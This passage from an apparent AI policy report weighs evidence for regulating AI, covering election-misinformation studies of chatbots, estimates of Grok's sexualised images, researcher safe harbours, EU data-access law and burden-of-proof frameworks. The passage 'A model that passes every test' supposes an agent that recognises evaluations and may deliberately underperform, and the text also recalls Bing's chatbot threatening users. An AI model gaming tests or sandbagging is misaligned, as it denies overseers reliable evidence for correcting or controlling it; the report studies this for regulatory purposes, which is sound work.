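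Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This could matter because, according to the website AI Productivity, election banners send Claude's users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting resource. A banner might lead a voter to the right deadline even if Claude's answer gives the wrong one.

IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the two interfaces and found them comparable. The strength of that evidence depends on how many answers it compared. With 100 answers from each interface, chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 percentage points, so the comparison might not reveal that Claude's public site had an error rate of 25% instead of 33%.

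A second study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), found a similar overall rate. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, put voters' questions about ten US states to six models in June. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 gave a complete and accurate answer 64% of the time, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This supports IFPG's finding that ChatGPT did better than Claude, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's objection, because the institute also reached both models through a programming interface.

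Both teams found that questions in Spanish got worse responses than questions in English. In the institute's study, 71% of answers in English were complete and accurate, but only 55% of those in Spanish were. IFPG found that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Other tests produced much higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates as high as 48%. The length of the responses may explain part of the gap. If each fact has a 2% chance of being wrong, a guide with 30 facts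 has a 45% chance of at least one error. Before comparing such figures, a regulator needs to know what the researchers asked for and what they counted as one error.

Developers often reply that a test doesn't resemble normal use. OpenAI said this about the persistent voters in NPR's test, and Fortune (2024) quotes a Meta spokesman who called an earlier election test "meaningless" for the same reason. This is a good objection to using a test result to estimate how many voters get bad advice, but a poor answer to evidence that a product gives false deadlines in reply to common questions. Developers have the records that would show how often people ask those questions.

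IFPG also benefited from asking the same questions for months and keeping the answers. On 20 October a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. A grader in September would probably have marked answers that quoted the firm's polls as correct. IFPG searched its stored answers and found 869 that quoted the polls, on 83 of the 85 days of collection (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*).

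### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, and three groups took samples. The first was AI Forensics, a European non-profit, which published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). On 22 January 2026, *The New York Times* published its own estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

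| | AI Forensics | *The New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 20,000 images | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 random images from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in 11 days |

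The totals come from a simple calculation:

estimated total = share of the sample × all images Grok posted

The *Times* got its count of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and 41% of that is 1.8 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's figures as 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and a total of 4.6 million.

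The two estimates differ mostly because the groups counted different things. Chance explains almost none of the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 is large enough to put CCDH's total within about 30,000 of 3 million, if its software classified the images correctly. AI Forensics provides a useful check. It found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which is about 43% of all the images. That is close to the *Times*'s figure, although the two teams used different samples and definitions.

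The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for that total. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some people may already have been wearing swimwear in the original photos.

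Later writers have dropped these qualifications. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and its definition of a sexualised image may be wider than a criminal court's. The low end of the range is still about 1,700 images a day. All these totals leave out Grok's own app and website, where people could make sexual images in private.

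### What regulators did with the estimates

Authorities in several countries acted before the two large estimates came out. France had opened an investigation by 5 January, when AI Forensics published its sample. Britain's communications regulator followed within days, and it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January and later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

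The large estimates therefore can't have prompted those first investigations, but they gave officials an idea of how large the problem was. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, four days after the estimates appeared. The *Times* article was also among the papers for a US House Judiciary Committee hearing on 4 February. The OECD's incident monitor classed the episode as an incident because the harm had already happened (*Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content*, 2026).

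Enforcement has been slower, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in mid-October. In December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle called the Commission's investigation a critical stress test for EU law. Investigators can ask X for data the samplers couldn't get, including the prompts, the original photos and the number of images people made in private.

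### What gets in the way

Collecting public posts can lead to a lawsuit. Elon Musk sued CCDH in 2023, claiming that it had broken the law when it gathered data showing a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its Grok estimate. A small organisation may decide that it can't afford the legal costs of such a case, even if it would win.

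Chatbots' terms of service commonly forbid automated collection from the website and attempts to bypass safeguards. A developer can close an account without going to court. The artist Reid Southen, for example, lost his accounts with the image generator Midjourney while investigating how readily it reproduced film scenes. The terms may also help explain why researchers use programming interfaces, which allow automated requests, even when they want to know what people see on the website. Hussain used ChatGPT's public site and reviewed every response by hand, which is feasible for 110 prompts but not for 150,000.

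Outside researchers also risk prosecution. Someone who tests whether a model will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests. In the US, the Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. But companies can still sue, and many tests of chatbots have little to do with security, so the policy may not cover them.

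Products also change faster than researchers can publish. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected its answers in June and published in September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic changed Claude's default instructions on voting advice shortly before NPR's story. Anyone who repeated either test now and got a better result couldn't easily tell whether the first result was wrong or the product had improved. Researchers can at least save every answer with its date, version and settings. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their full data to other researchers on request.

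Checking the answers probably takes more work than collecting them. The institute compiled correct answers from official sources, had a language model look for mistakes, and then had seven analysts grade the responses to ordinary questions. If checking one answer takes five minutes, checking all of IFPG's 151,872 would take one person about seven years of full-time work. This is why a study with a huge number of answers may base its error rate on a small sample.

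### A safe harbour and a shared channel

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing products in good faith, provided they protect users' privacy and report dangerous flaws responsibly. To separate researchers from criminals, a university or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, or review suspensions afterwards.

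Developers have reasons to hesitate. Someone studying a biology safeguard may send the same prompts as someone who wants a weapon, and a criminal could claim to be doing research. Vouching would help academics more than journalists or hobbyists, who may have no institution to vouch for them. A sensible compromise would be to protect tests of accuracy, bias and privacy without vetting, since questions such as IFPG's about polling places are very unlikely to help a criminal. Tests that could produce dangerous instructions would require vetting.

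Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release, as long as those evaluators follow certain rules. A developer can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. But the developer selects these evaluators, so the promise doesn't protect an organisation that opens an account and tests the model on its own.

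Progress elsewhere has depended on companies volunteering. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research. Earlier, in October 2024, US officials rejected researchers' request for an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. The Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the rule.

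Protected researchers still need somewhere to send their findings. In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect. Reporting to one company isn't enough, because the same trick often works on several models. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws for decades, published a notice about two such tricks that worked on many companies' chatbots.

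A shared channel for reporting flaws also has drawbacks. A central store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves, and developers could receive thousands of reports of the same wrong answer. A software company can usually fix a bug and close the report, but retraining a model may only make a failure rarer. The centre would therefore have to record how often a failure happens and under what conditions, as well as whether anyone has reported it.

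### What EU law lets researchers ask for

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or elections.

Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at non-profits, ask a platform directly for data that is already public. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Article 40(4) lets researchers at research organisations apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public. The regulator vets them and sends the request to the platform. This route opened in October 2025.

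The right has been hard to use against an unwilling company. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, asked X for public data in June 2025 to detect tools for making sexual images without consent. X refused, saying the application hadn't shown a link to the risks listed in the Act, and it had given many other applicants the same answer word for word. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, contrasts this with Apple's and Google's app stores, which made access fairly easy, and with Meta, which imposed burdensome rules.

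At the end of 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026. AlgorithmWatch's request for data was refused six months before the Grok scandal, and the data might have helped outsiders notice the trade in such tools earlier.

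Article 40 covers chatbots only in part. Grok's posts on X are public data on a designated platform, so researchers can request them, and they can make a similar case for the AI answers in Google's search results. A standalone chatbot falls under the article only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

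Designation could greatly help studies like IFPG's. Vetted researchers could ask OpenAI how many Europeans had asked ChatGPT about voting, and request a privacy-protected sample of the answers. They would still have to persuade a national regulator that the request was proportionate, and OpenAI could ask for changes to protect its trade secrets or its users' security. The EU's AI Act, which covers the models themselves, gives independent researchers no comparable right to data.

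## How much evidence is enough to act on?

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. Asking a developer for one more test requires much weaker evidence than withdrawing a product used by millions of people, because a mistaken request does far less damage.

A simple calculation makes this more exact. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *A* the cost of acting if it is safe, and *F* the cost of doing nothing if it is dangerous. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *F*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

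*p* > *A* / (*A* + *F*)

Suppose an attack would cost $1 billion and the regulator could prevent it by acting. Extra tests that cost $10 million are worth demanding once the probability of danger passes about 1%. A safeguard that costs $50 million in lost sales and blocked requests is worth requiring above about 5%, and a withdrawal that costs $500 million is worth ordering above 33%.

Regulators rarely know these costs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can price the harms. The formula still helps to put decisions in order, even when the numbers are guesses.

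### Five decisions

| Decision | Evidence that bears on it | If the regulator acts wrongly | If it wrongly fails to act | Which error usually costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class a model as high-risk | Computing power used in training, capability scores, number of users | Unnecessary paperwork and testing | Nobody looks for the danger | Failing to act |
| Demand more tests | Inconclusive or suspiciously clean results, incidents | Wasted money and staff time | Officials rely on false reassurance | Failing to act |
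| Require a safeguard | Abilities with safeguards off, misuse records, rates of wrongful refusal | Legitimate users get a worse product | Attackers get help, or an agent does damage | Failing to act, if the harm could be severe |
| Delay or withdraw a model | A severe danger that safeguards don't contain | Users lose a tool they depend on | Harm continues, perhaps irreversibly | Depends on the harm and the alternatives |
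| Change the law | Patterns across many models, incidents, forecasts, history | A bad rule may last for years | A gap may last for years | Depends on what the rule requires |

Rough evidence, such as computing power, can be enough to class a model as high-risk, because doing so mostly leads to closer scrutiny. But outsiders still need a way to spot mistakes. Under the US executive order, for example, the classified benchmark determines which models the government asks to see before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, check the assessments.

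Developers sometimes add safeguards before the evidence is clear, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If a safeguard turns out to be unnecessary, the developer can relax it later fairly easily.

Withdrawing a model is harder to reverse for users who have built their work around it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which examines a system of official approval for frontier models, still argues that regulators need the power to order recalls, because new behaviour can appear after release and a developer may profit from keeping an unsafe model on sale. A recall can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A regulator may therefore have to act on weaker evidence before an open-weight release than it would want before withdrawing a hosted chatbot.

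### Should new laws wait for evidence?

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. The same month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, made the fullest case for that position. Their argument has four steps:

1. Scientists have only a limited understanding of AI's risks.
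2. A major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.
3. "Highly committal" policy should therefore meet a high standard of evidence.
4. Studies of risk should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that knowledge is limited, but argue that this is partly because AI companies have reasons not to produce or share evidence. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing. If lawmakers wait for strong evidence, a company can delay a law by not looking for it.

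Some dangers also leave no evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the calculation used earlier for clean test results.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also complain that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors had company ties that the statement didn't disclose. A note later added to the statement says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These are good reasons to check a demand for more evidence carefully, but they don't show that the demand is wrong. A law based on a mistaken idea of the risk could still do harm, whatever the motives of the people who point this out.

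*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive rules, which restrict what a company may do, from process rules, which make it test, record or report something. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. The paper accepts that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it treats thin evidence as a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce more evidence.

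The two sides largely agree on this point. The 2024 statement calls for more transparency and for reports of harm after release, and suggests a register of capable models. The later California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends several kinds of "evidence-generating policy". It also argues that evidence can include more than observed harm, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act already contained some of these, and several US states have since written some into law.

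They still disagree about what to do if the evidence remains thin, and some rules are hard to classify. A duty to test a model for three months before release is a process rule, but for a developer it would work like a three-month ban. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for registration but wouldn't be for a three-month delay.

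The 2024 statement proposes a blueprint that sets out in advance which findings should lead to which responses. This is a partial solution, because people who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. Casper and colleagues find the statement's milestones too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. A blueprint would have to be specific, for example by requiring cyber filters on any model that breaks into a defended test network in half its attempts.

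### More dangerous than what?

A regulator is right to consider marginal risk when deciding whether a restriction would help. If a beginner can already find an attack method through a search engine, blocking one chatbot from explaining it achieves little.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much risk a model adds. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies examined in the paper left at least one step incomplete. The paper's own analysis found that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of people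 without their consent.

The finding on software flaws shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. It relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Less than three years later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended test network for about $50. That model isn't open-weight, but a regulator could hardly rely on that 2024 assumption now.

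The result also depends on which baseline a new model is compared with. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.3 percentage points over the previous model, and a developer accepts any increase below 0.5 points. After ten releases the chance has risen by 3 points, although each release stayed within the limit.

Using competitors' models as the baseline causes a similar problem. The policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to this comparison in their safety frameworks. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company might weaken its own. Under its framework, OpenAI would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would remain more protective than the rival.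 But a company may not know how capable the rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people using weakly protected models. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral objection that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse a company's own.

Older industries often set absolute limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours under US rules. Nobody can estimate such a probability for a language model, so developers use capability thresholds instead. Regulators could at least ask developers to compare a new model both with the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2023, and with the models on sale now. The fixed baseline would show how far the total risk has risen, and the current one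 would show whether restricting that model would make a difference. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use.

### Two attempts at a standard

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions:

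- The testers have considered every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands for.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Claims about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop development before a model gains the dangerous ability. Outside experts would review the developer's reasons for these assumptions. Development would halt if they found the reasons inadequate or if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger. Barnett and Thiergart admit that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative.

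Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, start from the regulator's side. Several of them work at the EU AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and they apply its three conditions to testing:

- A test is **suitable** if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to differences in ability, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
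- It is **necessary** if no less burdensome test would be equally informative. Burden includes money, time and intrusion into the developer's business.
- It is **balanced** if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit, given the model's risk and the developer's resources.

A regulator would start with tests that need few resources and move to harder ones if the results were worrying or unclear. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval needs few resources because it points the model to the relevant code. Given that help, a model's failure is informative, but its success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up, and CyberGym covers many more flaws but appears to need the most resources. Testing continues until evaluators are confident enough in their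 estimate of the risk, and how confident they need to be is a matter of judgement.

### A model that passes every test

A hypothetical new model is sold as an agent for office work. It fails in all 300 attempts to break into a simulated hospital network, and in 300 other runs it never uses a password it was told to leave alone. But tools that read its internal activity suggest that it often recognised the tests and took this into account.

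Under *Declare and Justify*, the developer would have to show that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The developer might be able to show this for misuse by people, for instance by training a copy of the model to cooperate and testing the copy. It probably couldn't show this for harm the model might cause on its own, so development would stop.

Under proportionality, by contrast, the regulator could justify more intrusive tests, such as rerunning the scenarios with the model's awareness suppressed. Simple tests can rule out a danger only if the model fails them unambiguously, and this model's failures are ambiguous. Tests that record only the model's answers are less burdensome, but they couldn't settle the question. Requiring the intrusive tests would be easier to defend for a large developer with millions of users than for a small one with a limited release. The paper doesn't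 give a rule for what to do if the intrusive tests are inconclusive too.

The regulator can use the formula from the start of this section to judge how far to go. Suppose it put the chance of danger at 10% before testing. With the same failure and recognition rates as in the earlier audit example (95% and 60%), clean results would reduce that chance only to about 6%. If the recognition rate were zero, they would reduce it to 0.6%.

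With the costs assumed earlier, 6% is enough to justify more tests and a safeguard, such as human approval before the agent acts outside the customer's own network. It is far too low to justify withdrawal. The safeguard is only narrowly justified, and would not be if the regulator's initial guess had been 7%. The case for more tests depends much less on such guesses.

### Who should have to prove what?

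| View | Burden of proof | What happens to the imagined model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2024 | Supporters of a highly committal law must show the risk | It stays on sale while research continues | Harm may come before proof |
| Casper and colleagues | Developers must produce evidence, though not proof of safety | Its developer documents the problem and outsiders assess it | Paperwork, and a danger may be on record but still uncontrolled |
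| Barnett and Thiergart | Developers must justify relying on their tests | Development stops | Society may lose useful models that were safe |
| Mougan and colleagues | The regulator must justify the tests it requires, and the developer must carry them out | It faces harder tests | Officials need time and expertise, and developers can dispute each demand |

Putting more of the burden of proof on developers has a practical justification. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers know far more than regulators, and that a rule for frontier models would cover only a few developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a legal parallel in a dissenting opinion in New Zealand's case over nuclear tests. The judge reasoned that when damage might be irreversible, the party creating the threat should bear the burden because it may hold most of the information. The paper also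 describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, which allows but doesn't require a government to restrict a product under uncertainty.

One of the strictest proposals, *Taking control* (2023), would prohibit development above a computing threshold unless the developer had positive evidence of safety, but it concedes that experts don't know how to provide such evidence. Until they do, the rule would in effect ban all development above the threshold. Some people would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban and justify losing whatever good the models would have done.

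A regulator can assign the burden of producing evidence separately from the burden of proving a case. Developers can always produce the evidence more easily, since they have the models and the records, but who must prove the case can depend on the decision. A regulator could demand a test on reasonable suspicion but need a strong case to withdraw a product already in use. A developer planning to release a model's weights would have to make the strong case itself. If the developer of the imagined model refused the harder tests, the regulator could reasonably require the safeguard until the developer agreed to them.
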